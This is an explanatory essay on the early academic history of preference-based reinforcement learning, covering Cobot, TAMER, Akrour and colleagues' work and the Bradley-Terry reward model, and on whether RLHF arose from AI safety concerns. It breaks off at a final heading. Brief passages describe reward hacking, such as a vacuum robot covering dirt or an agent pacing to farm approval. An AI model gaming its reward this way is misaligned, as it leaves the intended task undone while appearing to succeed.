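# Academic preference-based reinforcement learning and the 2017 human-preferences paper

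## Learning from human judgement and the question of where RLHF came from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. People compare samples of a system's behaviour and pick the ones they prefer. A separate model learns to predict those choices, and the system learns by trial and error to behave in ways that model scores highly. Companies use RLHF to turn a language model, which has only learned to continue text, into an assistant that answers requests. Researchers have also used it on simulated robots and video games.

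Public accounts tend to trace RLHF to AI safety research, and above all to Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who led alignment work at OpenAI. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to behave as their makers intend. The US standards agency NIST, in its staff biography *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), credits him with having "pioneered work on" RLHF and classes it as a foundational safety technique. Axios gave him similar credit in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, listed RLHF among the achievements of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good.

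*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presents its key contribution as scaling up an existing approach. It describes collecting human comparisons, learning a reward from them and training an agent on that reward, and states that "This basic approach has been explored in the past" ("considered previously" in the preprint). It cites 2012 and 2014 papers by the machine learning researcher Riad Akrour and his co-authors as following the same approach. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) goes back slightly further, to two academic papers from 2011 that independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL), in which an agent learns from comparisons instead of numerical rewards.

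The name adds to the confusion. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, papers began using the term RLHF as an alternative to PbRL only in 2021 and 2022, and at first the two terms meant the same thing. Searching for the origin of the name therefore leads to AI companies and language models, even though the method originated in academic work on small robots and toy control problems.

### A robot and a table

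Christiano and colleagues' example of a hard task is getting a robot to clean a table. In reinforcement learning (RL), the program that controls the robot is called the agent. At each step it receives a description of the situation, called the state, which here might consist of a camera image and the angles of the robot's joints. It then picks an action, such as moving the arm two centimetres to the left. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in one attempt, and a segment is a short clip of a trajectory.

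The reward function gives each step a number. The return is the sum of these numbers along a trajectory, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the robot earns 1 for every crumb that leaves the table, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. A trajectory that removes crumbs at the first and third steps has a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. One that removes them at the first and second steps has a return of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, so training will favour the second trajectory. Over many attempts, the agent tries actions and the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards those that raised the return. Researchers usually model this setting as a Markov decision process, which means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

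In this set-up, the agent learns what the task is only from the reward, so if the designer cares about the varnish, the reward has to depend partly on it.

### Why a hand-written reward goes wrong

Writing a reward for a clean table is difficult because the reward has to be a function of the robot's sensors, and no sensor measures cleanliness. The designer can use a proxy, such as the number of dark specks in the camera image. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that earns its reward when its camera detects no dirt. The robot earns the same reward for covering the dirt as for removing it. This is reward hacking, in which the agent maximises its reward without doing the task.

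Wirth and colleagues list three further, more mundane difficulties. One is giving the learner enough guidance. A robot that gets a reward only once the whole table is clean will almost never get one while it is still acting at random, so it has nothing to learn from. Designers respond by adding rewards for intermediate steps, which the field calls reward shaping. Points for touching the sponge may help the robot find it, but the robot may also learn to keep touching the sponge instead of cleaning the table.

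It is also hard to choose a reward for events that should never happen. Wirth and colleagues mention a study of cancer treatment in which a patient's death should be avoided no matter what. The natural penalty is minus infinity, but standard algorithms break down on infinite rewards, so the designer has to choose a finite number, and any finite number implies that enough benefit elsewhere would make up for a death. Trade-offs between ordinary goals raise a milder form of the same problem. If clearing a crumb earns 1 point and breaking a glass loses 5, a policy that clears six extra crumbs by sweeping a glass onto the floor gains 1 point overall. Most people would call that a bad trade, but few could say in advance what the penalty for breaking a glass should be. In practice, the designer tries some numbers, looks at the resulting behaviour and tries again.

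These difficulties supply two different reasons to replace hand-written rewards. A roboticist may be tired of tuning numbers, while someone worried about much more capable systems may see the vacuum cleaner as a small example of a machine pursuing a goal its makers never intended. Christiano and colleagues gave both reasons within two paragraphs, writing that hard-to-specify goals limit what RL can be used for and that the same difficulty "underlies recent concerns about misalignment". Wirth and colleagues cite a 2016 safety paper for reward hacking, but the rest of their list is about engineering effort and expert knowledge. Because their survey appeared at the end of 2017, it doesn't show what the university groups were worried about when they started.

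### Four sources of instruction

A coded reward is only one way to tell an agent what to do. The designer has to anticipate the situations the agent will meet, including unusual ones, and assign them values in advance. After that the designer's work is done, because a program can compute the reward for millions of steps without anyone watching.

Learning from demonstrations instead requires a person who can do the task. The person cleans the table, or steers the robot through cleaning it, and the agent either copies the behaviour (imitation learning) or works out which reward function would explain it and trains on that (inverse reinforcement learning). This suits tasks that people do well with a body like the robot's but, as Christiano and colleagues point out, works rather badly for a machine that has many joints and does not resemble a human. Kaufmann and colleagues add that many different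 rewards can explain the same demonstration, that the agent struggles to do better than its teacher, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. For example, a person may drive faster than they would like to be driven.

With evaluative feedback, the person has to recognise good work but doesn't need the skill to do it. They watch the robot and approve or disapprove of what it has just done, perhaps with a button or a number. Several groups trained agents this way in the 2000s, including the makers of a system called TAMER. The person has to grade consistently, which is harder than it sounds. Kaufmann and colleagues note that a score for a single piece of behaviour has no fixed reference point, and that people tend to judge against how the agent currently behaves. A clumsy wipe that earned praise on the first morning may earn disapproval once the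 robot has improved. If a person's approval serves directly as the reward, they also have to be present throughout training, and Christiano and colleagues say that modern RL systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

With comparisons, the person picks the better of two pieces of behaviour, so there is no rating scale to drift. How hard the choice is depends on what the person compares. Wirth and colleagues distinguish preferences between actions, states and trajectories. To choose between two actions, say picking up the cup or wiping around it, the person has to foresee how each will turn out many steps later. Choosing between states is slightly easier, and choosing between whole trajectories is easiest because the person can see how both attempts ended.

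Comparing recordings is easier for the person but leaves the algorithm more to infer. If someone prefers the second of two five-minute recordings, the agent still has to work out which of the several thousand movements in it deserve the credit. The choice may also reflect the starting conditions rather than the robot's behavior, for example if one recording begins with a nearly clean table and the other with a filthy one. A comparison also carries little information, at most one bit if the person must name a winner, while a rating allows finer gradations. However, Wirth and colleagues think it unclear whether an expert can convey those gradations reliably.

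Comparisons have no general advantage over the other sources. A person who can write down a good reward should do so, and a skilled demonstration conveys far more information per minute than a series of comparisons. Comparisons are worth using for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can neither demonstrate it nor put a number on it.

### From choices to scores

An RL algorithm needs a number for every step, so it cannot train on "the second one was better". Many PbRL methods, and the 2017 paper, therefore use a reward model, a learned function that gives higher numbers to preferred behaviour. Wirth and colleagues call it a utility function, partly because the model's estimate of the person's standards can change during training. Once fitted, the model can score new behaviour without further input from the person, which saves human time. It also creates a new risk, because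 the agent learns from the model's mistakes as much as from what it gets right.

To fit the model, one needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a statistical method for paired comparisons, long before anyone had either robots or AI safety in mind for it. For two clips A and B, add up the predicted rewards over the steps of each clip. Then

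P(person prefers A to B) = e^(sum for A) / (e^(sum for A) + e^(sum for B))

where e is the constant 2.718. Say that the reward model gives the three steps of clip A the values 0.5, 1 and 0.5, and the three steps of clip B the values 1, 0 and 0. The sums are 2 and 1. The predicted probability that the person picks A is e^2 / (e^2 + e^1) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73.

Only the gap between the sums matters, so sums of 102 and 101 also give 0.73. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other, and the absolute level is set by convention.

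The algorithm learns the unknown rewards from the person's known choices, adjusting the rewards until those choices become probable. The standard measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual choice. If the person picks A in the example, the error is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the person picks B, it is −ln 0.27, about 1.31, and the algorithm makes a larger correction, lowering the scores of the steps in A and raising those in B. One choice does not show which steps were responsible, but over hundreds of choices, steps that repeatedly appear in chosen clips get higher scores, so the algorithm learns rewards for single steps from choices between whole clips.

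The formula assumes that people rarely make mistakes when the gap is large, but a tired person can press the wrong key at any time. It also puts all behaviour on a single scale. A person who sees one robot clean quickly and another clean gently may be unable to rank them, and Wirth and colleagues note that a single score for every trajectory is guaranteed to exist only if every pair can be compared.

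### Three questions about origin

"Who invented RLHF?" combines three questions that may have different answers: who had the idea, who made it work at scale, and whose motive shaped its use. In a footnote, Alexander supports crediting effective altruism by saying that OpenAI's safety team wrote the original paper and that at least two of its authors identify with the movement. That is evidence about who did the work in 2017, but it doesn't establish whether the idea was theirs.

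Here, RLHF counts as safety-born to the extent that people acting on the safety motive brought it about. The safety motive is the aim of keeping advanced AI systems from pursuing goals their makers did not intend, as distinct from the aim of making agents easier or cheaper to train. A worry about reward hacking is not enough by itself to show this motive, since reward hacking also concerns people who only want an agent to do its task properly.

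The idea behind RLHF came from concern about advanced AI only if that concern motivated the first people to fit a reward model to human judgements and train an agent on it. The dates, citations and stated aims of the early papers can settle most of this question. When TIME interviewed Christiano about the method's development, he did not claim that alignment researchers had the idea first. He credited both his own long-standing thinking about alignment and earlier work on learning values from people, especially in robotics.

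Credit for scaling the method depends on who did the engineering that took it from small problems to deep neural networks and then to language models, and on whether others were about to do it anyway. The second question is harder to answer. Christiano and colleagues placed their own work in a "recent trend of scaling reward learning methods", and cited papers from 2016 and 2017 that had scaled inverse reinforcement learning and imitation learning.

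The researchers' job titles and affiliations are weak evidence that a safety motive shaped RLHF, because a safety team can build exactly what any other team would have built. The motive shaped RLHF only if it changed decisions about which problem to take up, whose judgements to collect, and what to apply the method to next. The test is whether somebody who only wanted cheaper training would have decided differently.

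## Training agents by human approval, 2001 to 2013

Researchers trained agents on people's approval for about a decade before anyone trained them on comparisons. In the earliest systems, a person's approval replaced the coded reward or added to it, and an ordinary RL algorithm trained the agent on that reward. In 2008 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, separated the process into two steps. Their system, TAMER, fits a model to the trainer's approval and has the agent act on the model's predictions. A learned model of human judgement is half of what later became RLHF, so Knox and Stone's reasons for building one are direct evidence about whether the idea came from concern about advanced AI.

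### Approval as ordinary reward

LambdaMOO, founded in 1990, was a text-only online world where people typed commands to talk, walk between rooms and act out gestures. Cobot, a program that logged in like any other user, spent most of its time in the living room and at first spoke only when addressed. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues wanted it to speak unprompted, but expected any rules they wrote for this to be inaccurate and soon outdated, so in *Cobot* (2001) they let the users train it.

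Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as introducing two users to each other, quoting a sentence from the Boston Globe or staying silent. Any user could type "reward" or "punish" in response. Hugs and spanks, which LambdaMOO users already exchanged, counted as weaker signals. The RL algorithm credited each signal to Cobot's latest action and assigned some of it to earlier ones. Cobot kept a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was in the room, so that one keen trainer could not impose their preferences on everyone.

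Between May and October 2000, 254 users gave Cobot 3,171 rewards and punishments. Cobot took 63,123 actions in that time, so at most about one in twenty drew any response. One user, User M, gave 594 of the responses and was very fond of "roll calls", a word game in which people sign up to a statement such as being tired of Monica Lewinsky. The policy for User M came to choose roll calls with probability 0.99. Most users gave far too little feedback to produce such a strong preference, and their policies stayed close to random.

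Cobot's average reward fell over time, which would usually mean the experiment had failed. Isbell and colleagues concluded that average reward was the wrong measure for human trainers. Users grew bored with things they had once enjoyed, and satisfied users stopped rewarding Cobot at all, whereas a coded reward function rewards good behaviour every time. User M gave less feedback even as Cobot learned to do what User M liked.

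Other researchers borrowed from dog training. In clicker training, the trainer pairs the sound of a small clicking device with food until the click works as a reward by itself, then uses it to reward closer and closer approximations of a trick. Psychologists call this gradual process shaping, which is different from reward shaping in RL. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997) describes a mobile robot that learned several tasks this way. In *Robotic clicker training* (2002), Kaplan, Oudeyer and colleagues applied the method to AIBO, Sony's four-legged robot pet. In *Integrated learning for interactive synthetic characters* (2002), Blumberg, Downie and colleagues trained a simulated dog, which learned sequences of actions and associated them with spoken commands. The robot-pet work was meant for entertainment. Kaplan and Oudeyer's patent on the technique,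 *Training of autonomous robots*, lists the owner's satisfaction in "taming" a robot as one of its aims.

Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, studied how people use a reward button. Their participants trained a simulated robot in a virtual kitchen. The robot used Q-learning, an RL method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward for each action in each state, and its reward was the sum of rewards from the environment and the person. Participants could also aim a reward at a particular object. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, recount that when the robot faced an empty bowl or tray it had never touched, 15 of 18 people rewarded the object. These participants were encouraging the robot's next action, but an RL algorithm credits reward to past actions. Thomaz and Breazeal then modified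 the robot to accept guidance about what to do next, and in a second study it learned significantly better.

### How TAMER works

Stone had helped make Cobot. In *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), Knox and Stone (2008) kept the live feedback but removed every other source of information about what the agent should do. The task is a Markov decision process without a reward function, and in their words, "Behavior is correct if and only if the human trainer deems it correct."

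The trainer watches the agent on a screen and has one key for approval and one for disapproval. At each time step, the program does the following:

1. It reads h, the trainer's feedback since the last step. Approval makes h positive, disapproval makes it negative, and several presses make it stronger. If the trainer pressed nothing, h is zero.
2. If h is not zero, the program subtracts the feedback that the model predicted for the agent's last action. It then adjusts the model to shrink this error.
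3. If h is zero, it leaves the model alone.
4. It looks at the new state, predicts the feedback for each available action, and takes the action with the highest prediction.

Knox and Stone's first test was Tetris, in which pieces made of four squares fall onto a stack, full rows disappear, and the game ends when the stack reaches the top. An action here is the final placement of a piece. The model describes a placement by how it changes the board, using features such as the height of each column and the number of holes, meaning empty cells with a filled cell above them. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get its prediction. After feedback, each weight changes by

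step size × (h − predicted h) × feature

A simplified model might have only two features, the change in the number of holes and the change in the height of the tallest column. Both weights start at 0, and the step size is 0.1. The agent drops a piece that leaves two new holes and raises the tallest column by one row, and the trainer presses the disapproval key once, so h is −1. The model predicted 0, so the error is −1. The weight for holes becomes 0.1 × (−1) × 2 = −0.2, and the weight for height becomes 0.1 × (−1) × 1 = −0.1. If the next piece can either open one hole without adding height (predicted feedback −0.2) or add one row of height without opening a hole (−0.1), the agent chooses the second option. After one key press, it treats a hole as twice as bad as a row of height. The trainer may not have meant that, but later key presses can correct it.

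The same mechanism gets the agent to try new actions. RL algorithms usually take some random actions to discover better ones, whereas TAMER's agent always takes the action with the highest prediction. If the trainer dislikes that action, repeated disapproval lowers its prediction until another action's is higher. This fails when the trainer doesn't know the best action, and Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, accept that such tasks need some other way of choosing actions.

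The rule about zeros deals with the lack of feedback that had puzzled Cobot's makers. A standard RL algorithm would treat a missing key press as a reward of zero and gradually lower the value it assigns to behaviour the trainer used to praise. But the trainer may have looked away, or left because the agent was already good enough. Skipping the update lets the agent keep performing the task after the trainer leaves.

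Knox and colleagues point out that trainers also raise their standards as the agent improves. The model therefore has to learn in small steps and let new feedback override old feedback. The agent will behave correctly as long as the model ranks actions in the order the trainer would, so the model doesn't have to predict the exact strength of the trainer's reaction.

### Why the agent looks only one step ahead

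An ordinary RL agent that received the key presses as reward would try to maximise approval over the long run. TAMER's agent maximises only the approval it expects for its next action, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already considered the action's long-term effects. In draughts, for example, a trainer may disapprove of a move that loses no pieces because she can see that it will lose the game. Her feedback already reflects the move's consequences, so an agent that added up future feedback would count the same consequences several times.

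Maximising total approval can also produce absurd behaviour. Suppose a trainer praises a robot for every step towards a door, and the attempt ends when the robot goes through it. If she scolds the robot less for stepping back than she praises it for stepping forward, it can collect more approval by walking back and forth than by going through the door. A robot that considers only the trainer's feedback on its next step would go straight through.

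Each key press labels an action as good or bad, so fitting the model is supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that come with the right answer. Knox and Stone wrote that their algorithm should not be seen as RL in the textbook sense. The difference in code is small, though. The online supplement to Knox and Stone's *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) lists the changes that convert Sarsa, a standard RL algorithm that estimates how much future reward each action leads to, into their algorithm. The programmer sets the discount factor to 0, so that future reward is ignored, and replaces the coded reward with h. The agent always takes the highest-scoring action and skips the update when h is 0. The programmer also switches off the mechanism that passes credit back to earlier actions and uses a smaller step size.

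Knox and colleagues said they had not experimentally tested the assumption that trainers look ahead, although they took the good results in Tetris as support for it. Looking ahead is also hard for the trainer, for the same reason that comparing single actions is.

### Matching a key press to an action

In Tetris, a piece takes more than a second to fall, so the trainer has time to judge each placement. Mountain Car, a standard test problem, is much faster. A car sits in a valley between two hills, and its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it has to rock back and forth to build up speed. The car chooses an action about every 150 milliseconds, and by the time the trainer has reacted to one action, the car has taken several more.

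Knox and Stone handle this by spreading each key press over the recent time steps. They start from f(x), a probability density for the trainer's reaction time, which expresses how likely it is that the trainer is responding to something that happened x seconds ago. If a time step began t_i seconds before the key press and ended t_(i−1) seconds before it, its credit is

credit = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from t_(i−1) to t_i

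This is the probability that the trainer was responding to that step. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that reaction times are uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. The density is then 1/0.4 = 2.5 inside that range and 0 outside it, so the credit for a step is 2.5 times the part of the step that lies within the range. If a key press arrives exactly at the end of a time step, the last four steps get these credits:

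| Time step | Seconds before the key press | Part between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0 to 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second latest | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Third latest | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| Fourth latest | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.375 |

The latest action gets no credit, because nobody could have reacted to it yet. The program multiplies the features of each step by that step's credit, adds the results and updates the model as if the trainer had judged this blend as a single action. Some credit goes to the wrong steps, but over many key presses the steps that the trainer keeps responding to should stand out.

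The uniform distribution was a simplification. Knox and colleagues had proposed a gamma distribution, which rises quickly and then tails off, because it resembles the reaction times that the psychologist William Hockley measured in 1984 when people searched a display and pressed a button. Both distributions assume that trainers respond to past actions, but Thomaz and Breazeal had found that people often don't. To address this, Knox and Stone told the Mountain Car trainers not to give feedback for actions they only expected the agent to take.

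### The experiments

Nine people trained Tetris agents for Knox and Stone. Five had a background in AI, and four had no background in computer science. Knox and Stone told them nothing about how the agent learned. Whoever trained the best-playing agent would win a choice of good vodka or dinner.

By their third game, TAMER's agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. The closest rival among programs that learned without a person cleared 5 lines in its third game and needed about 120 games to reach 50. An earlier version of that rival had cleared about 42 lines by its third game, but its makers rejected it because it then got worse. The gain in speed was still large, although TAMER's trainers had first practised on other agents, which the figure of three games doesn't include.

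Other programs played far better than TAMER's agents when given enough games to learn from. Policy search methods, which try out whole policies and keep the ones that score well, had learned nothing after a hundred games, but a genetic algorithm reached 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games, and another method reached 348,895 after 5,000. Most of TAMER's trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent any further.

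Knox and Stone suspected that the model was limiting the agent's performance, either because its step size was constant or because a weighted sum of board features was too simple to capture the trainer's judgement. A later demonstration gives some support to the second explanation. *Interactive Shaping of a Tetris Agent Using the TAMER Framework* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes how visitors to a robotics exhibition trained agents that used 46 features instead of the original 21. Knox and Stone estimated, from anecdotal evidence, that a good trainer could now get the agent to clear five to ten times as many lines. That would still be less than 1% of what the best policy search methods achieved.

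Nineteen people used TAMER to train Mountain Car agents for three runs of 20 episodes each, and Knox and Stone counted the first run as practice. They compared the results with two versions of Sarsa, one tuned for the first 3 episodes and one for the first 20. On average, TAMER did consistently better than the 3-episode version. It beat the 20-episode version for about five episodes, and after that the two were comparable. The best five trainers beat both versions throughout, while the worst five did somewhat worse than the 20-episode version. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen. If anything, the comparison favored Sarsa, because Knox and Stone tuned it over fifty or more rounds of trials that are not counted in its score.

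These experiments are good evidence that human approval can speed up learning, but weaker evidence that it can replace a reward function, because both tasks already had one. Knox and Stone hid the coded reward from the agent but told the trainers to maximise it, and then used it to measure the results. The experiments also didn't test whether people can train an agent to do something they can't do themselves. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone told the trainers, who were AI students and postdocs, to drive the car until they had a clear idea of the fastest route before training an agent.

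### Motives and funding

Knox and Stone's main argument was that a person who already understands a task can save an agent many of the attempts it would need to learn by trial and error. An agent may need hundreds or thousands of attempts, which is acceptable in a simulator but dangerous on a mountain road. They wrote that a self-driving car should not learn by crashing into barriers and endangering pedestrians, and that an investment program should not learn by losing its firm's money. Repeated attempts also wear out robots.

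Their other aim was to let people without technical training teach machines. At the time, people usually passed knowledge to an agent by programming it. They could also give demonstrations or verbal advice, but an adviser has to know exactly what went wrong. As Knox and colleagues put it, "everyone's a critic," and judging the result is easier than giving a demonstration or advice.

Some of Knox and Stone's reasons come closer to alignment. In the 2008 paper, they pointed out that it is hard to write a reward for driving that balances speed, staying on the road and avoiding obstacles, and that the right behaviour for an agent that serves people may depend on whom it serves. Somebody worried about advanced AI could have made the same points, but Knox and Stone used them to draw practical conclusions about which tasks an agent could learn and who could teach it. The dangers they described come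 from an agent that hasn't learned its task yet, whereas the safety motive concerns one that has become very capable at pursuing the wrong goal.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded the 2008 work through a CAREER award, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded it through its Bootstrap Learning programme. The 2009 papers acknowledge the same DARPA programme and an NSF graduate fellowship. This funding fits the stated aims. If fitting a model to human approval and acting on it counts as the first half of RLHF, then its inventors came to it because they wanted training to take fewer resources and be easier to use.

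### Coded reward and longer horizons

TAMER learned quickly but then stopped improving, while agents with a coded reward started slowly and ended up much better. By 2009 Knox and Stone planned to combine the two, relying on the person early in training and on the coded reward for fine-tuning later. Their first paper on the combination, in 2010, won a best student paper award at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, and they published a second in 2012.

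Knox and colleagues had warned against simply adding human feedback to coded reward, the method used in the virtual kitchen. Trainers already take the future into account when they give feedback, while coded reward doesn't, so the sum no longer has a clear meaning. Someone also has to decide how many points a key press is worth compared with, say, a cleared line in Tetris, which requires either a lot of tuning or a trainer who understands the coded reward.

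Knox also worked on relaxing the assumption that the agent should look only one step ahead. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*, call such learning myopic and admit that it forces the trainer to micromanage. A myopic robot heading to a charging station needs approval for each turn along the way. If it could plan for future approval, the trainer could reward it for arriving and leave it to find the route, which is how RL normally works with a coded reward.

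Knox and Stone found that all five of the other projects they knew of that used human reward were also myopic, though less so than TAMER. In one of these, Pilarski and colleagues in 2011 trained a controller for a myoelectric prosthesis, an artificial limb that responds to electrical signals from the wearer's muscles. They used an actor-critic algorithm, in which one part of the program chooses actions and another estimates how much reward will follow. The wearer of an artificial limb is a good example of the kind of user Knox and Stone had in mind, someone who can tell whether a movement is right but has no reason to know how to program it.

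In 2013 Knox and Stone published what they believed to be the first successful non-myopic method for learning from human reward. This brought the research closer to RLHF in robots and games, where the agent plans ahead to maximise the learned reward over many steps. Knox and colleagues demonstrated the non-myopic algorithms on a simple grid navigation task, and used TAMER to teach a robot called Nexi to follow or keep away from its trainer. They reported that TAMER still worked better than the best non-myopic method for many complex tasks.

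## Preference-based policy learning by Akrour and colleagues, 2011 to 2014

In 2011, Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, computer scientists in the TAO group at Université Paris-Sud, built a learning method in which a person waits until an attempt is over and says only whether it was better than an earlier one. TAMER's trainers had judged single actions while the agent was still moving. The 2011 paper was one of two that year that introduced PbRL (the other, from Johannes Fürnkranz's group, ranks actions). Akrour and his colleagues added a way of choosing which attempt to show the person next in 2012, and had a model of the person's mistakes by 2014.

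### Robots that nobody could steer or score

In swarm robotics, many small and possibly unreliable robots do a job together. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag explained why the usual ways of instructing a robot work poorly for a swarm. An expert can't demonstrate the task, because "she can hardly impersonate the swarm robot" and usually doesn't know what each robot should be doing. They compared the problem to designing an ant's behaviour so that the colony achieves a given task. Simulators don't help much either, because the computation they need grows faster than the size of the swarm, and manufacturing tolerances make real robots differ from one another.

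*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) points out that rewards are also hard to specify for a robot swarm, because the designer can define the target behaviour only for the swarm as a whole and doesn't know the reward for an individual robot. An expert can still tell a better attempt from a worse one. Akrour's research was funded by Symbrion, a European project on robots that dock with each other to form a larger machine.

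### Fitting a score to rankings

The 2011 method repeats four steps:

1. The robot demonstrates a policy for a fixed time.
2. The expert ranks the attempt against the earlier ones. In the later papers, she compares it only with the best so far.
3. A ranking algorithm fits a score that agrees with her rankings as far as possible.
4. The robot tries out new policies on its own, scores them, and picks one to demonstrate next.

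Akrour and colleagues based the score for each attempt on the robot's own log of sensor readings and motor commands. The program groups similar log entries into clusters, called sensorimotor states, and creates a new cluster whenever an entry is far from all existing ones. Nobody has to define a wall or a target for the program. It then describes an attempt by the fraction of time the robot spent in each cluster. The score is a weighted sum of these fractions, similar in form to TAMER's predictions in Tetris.

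Each ranked pair produces an error, the hinge loss. If d is the score of the preferred attempt minus the score of the other, then

loss = max(0, 1 − d)

The loss is zero when the preferred attempt scores at least 1 higher than the other, and it grows steadily as the gap shrinks or reverses. Akrour and colleagues wrote this in an equivalent form, as a set of constraints that the program may violate for a penalty. The program chooses the weights that minimise half the sum of the squared weights plus C times the total loss. The first term keeps the weights small, and C sets how much the expert's rankings matter relative to that term.

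For example, a robot might have two sensorimotor states, "close to a wall" and "open floor". In attempt A it spends 0.8 of its time near the wall and 0.2 on open floor. In attempt B the fractions are 0.3 and 0.7, and the expert prefers B. The table compares four choices of weights under C = 1, as in the 2011 paper, and C = 100, as in the 2012 paper.

| Weight for wall, floor | Score of A | Score of B | d | Loss | Total, C = 1 | Total, C = 100 |
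|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| −0.5, 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.25 |
| −1, 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −2, 2 | −1.2 | 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

With C = 1 the program gives −0.5 and 0.5, and with C = 100 it gives −1 and 1. Either way, it can now score an attempt that the expert has never seen. Unlike the hinge loss, the Bradley-Terry error is still 0.31 at a gap of 1 and never reaches zero. The hinge loss also gives no probability that the expert will prefer one attempt over another, so it doesn't measure how reliable she is.

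### Searching for the next policy

The fitted score gives a weight of zero to any sensorimotor state that hasn't yet appeared in a demonstration, so maximising the score alone would not reward the robot for reaching new states. Akrour and colleagues therefore added a bonus for policies that visit different states from those already demonstrated. They searched for policies using a simple form of artificial evolution. In one of their tests, the program made seven random variants of the current best policy, ran each, kept the best, and repeated this ten times, so the robot made 70 attempts for each one it showed the expert.

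The method was designed to work without a simulator, but Akrour and colleagues tested it in one so that others could reproduce the results. A fixed rule replaced the expert. In a maze, the rule ranked a demonstration higher if the robot got closer to the goal or reached it sooner. The robot had eight infrared sensors with a range of 6 cm, so it could not tell apart places far from a wall. On average it reached the goal after 39 demonstrations, while a version that showed the expert every candidate needed 140. In a second task, two robots had to explore an arena while staying near each other, and the learned score made learning about ten times faster.

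Two other results show where the gain came from. On a small grid, a search that only looked for new behaviour found the best policy in about 20 demonstrations, compared with 30 for the preference method, but it did poorly in the maze. When Akrour and colleagues fitted the score to the weights of the robot's neural network instead of its behaviour, the advantage over the version without a score disappeared. A tiny change in those weights can make a robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle and end up in a very different place.

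### Choosing what to show the expert

The 2011 method gives a bonus for any new behaviour, however unpromising. APRIL (Active Preference-learning based Reinforcement Learning) replaces this bonus with an estimate of how useful the next demonstration will be. Akrour and colleagues adapted the idea from recommender systems, which must also learn a person's taste while offering things the person might like.

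After each comparison, the robot keeps the better of two attempts. APRIL asks how good that attempt can be expected to be:

expected utility of selection = average of max(score of new attempt, score of best so far)

APRIL averages over all the weights that fit the expert's answers so far. Suppose that only two sets of weights fit and are equally plausible. The best attempt so far scores 0.5 under both. Candidate X scores 0.55 under both, while candidate Y scores 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. Y's average score is 0.5, lower than X's. But if Y turns out badly, the expert will reject it and the robot will still have its old best. The expected utility of showing Y is therefore (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.7, against 0.55 for X, so APRIL shows Y. It doesn't use questions to find out which of two bad attempts is worse, because it is designed to find a good policy rather than to model the expert's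 preferences accurately.

With many features, averaging over every plausible set of weights takes too long. APRIL instead fits the ranking twice, once as if the expert had preferred the new attempt and once as if she had preferred the old one. It takes the new attempt's score from the first fit and the old attempt's score from the second. An answer that conflicts with her earlier ones is harder to fit, so APRIL treats it as less likely and gives that fit less influence. Akrour and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut lacks the near-optimality guarantees of the exact calculation.

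They tried APRIL on Mountain Car and on a model of cancer treatment, in which a program sets a drug dose each month for a year. A higher dose shrinks the tumour but is more toxic to the patient. A rule again replaced the expert and made no mistakes. On each problem, APRIL needed about 15 comparisons to match inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning had received a complete expert demonstration, and took two rounds on the cancer problem and seven on Mountain Car.

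The cancer test is less convincing as a model of medical decisions. The rule favoured the treatment that ended with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity. This fixes the trade-off between the two in advance, a step that comparisons were supposed to spare the doctor. The experiment shows that APRIL can recover a hidden formula from few answers, but a doctor may not have such a formula in mind when comparing treatments.

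### Experts who make mistakes

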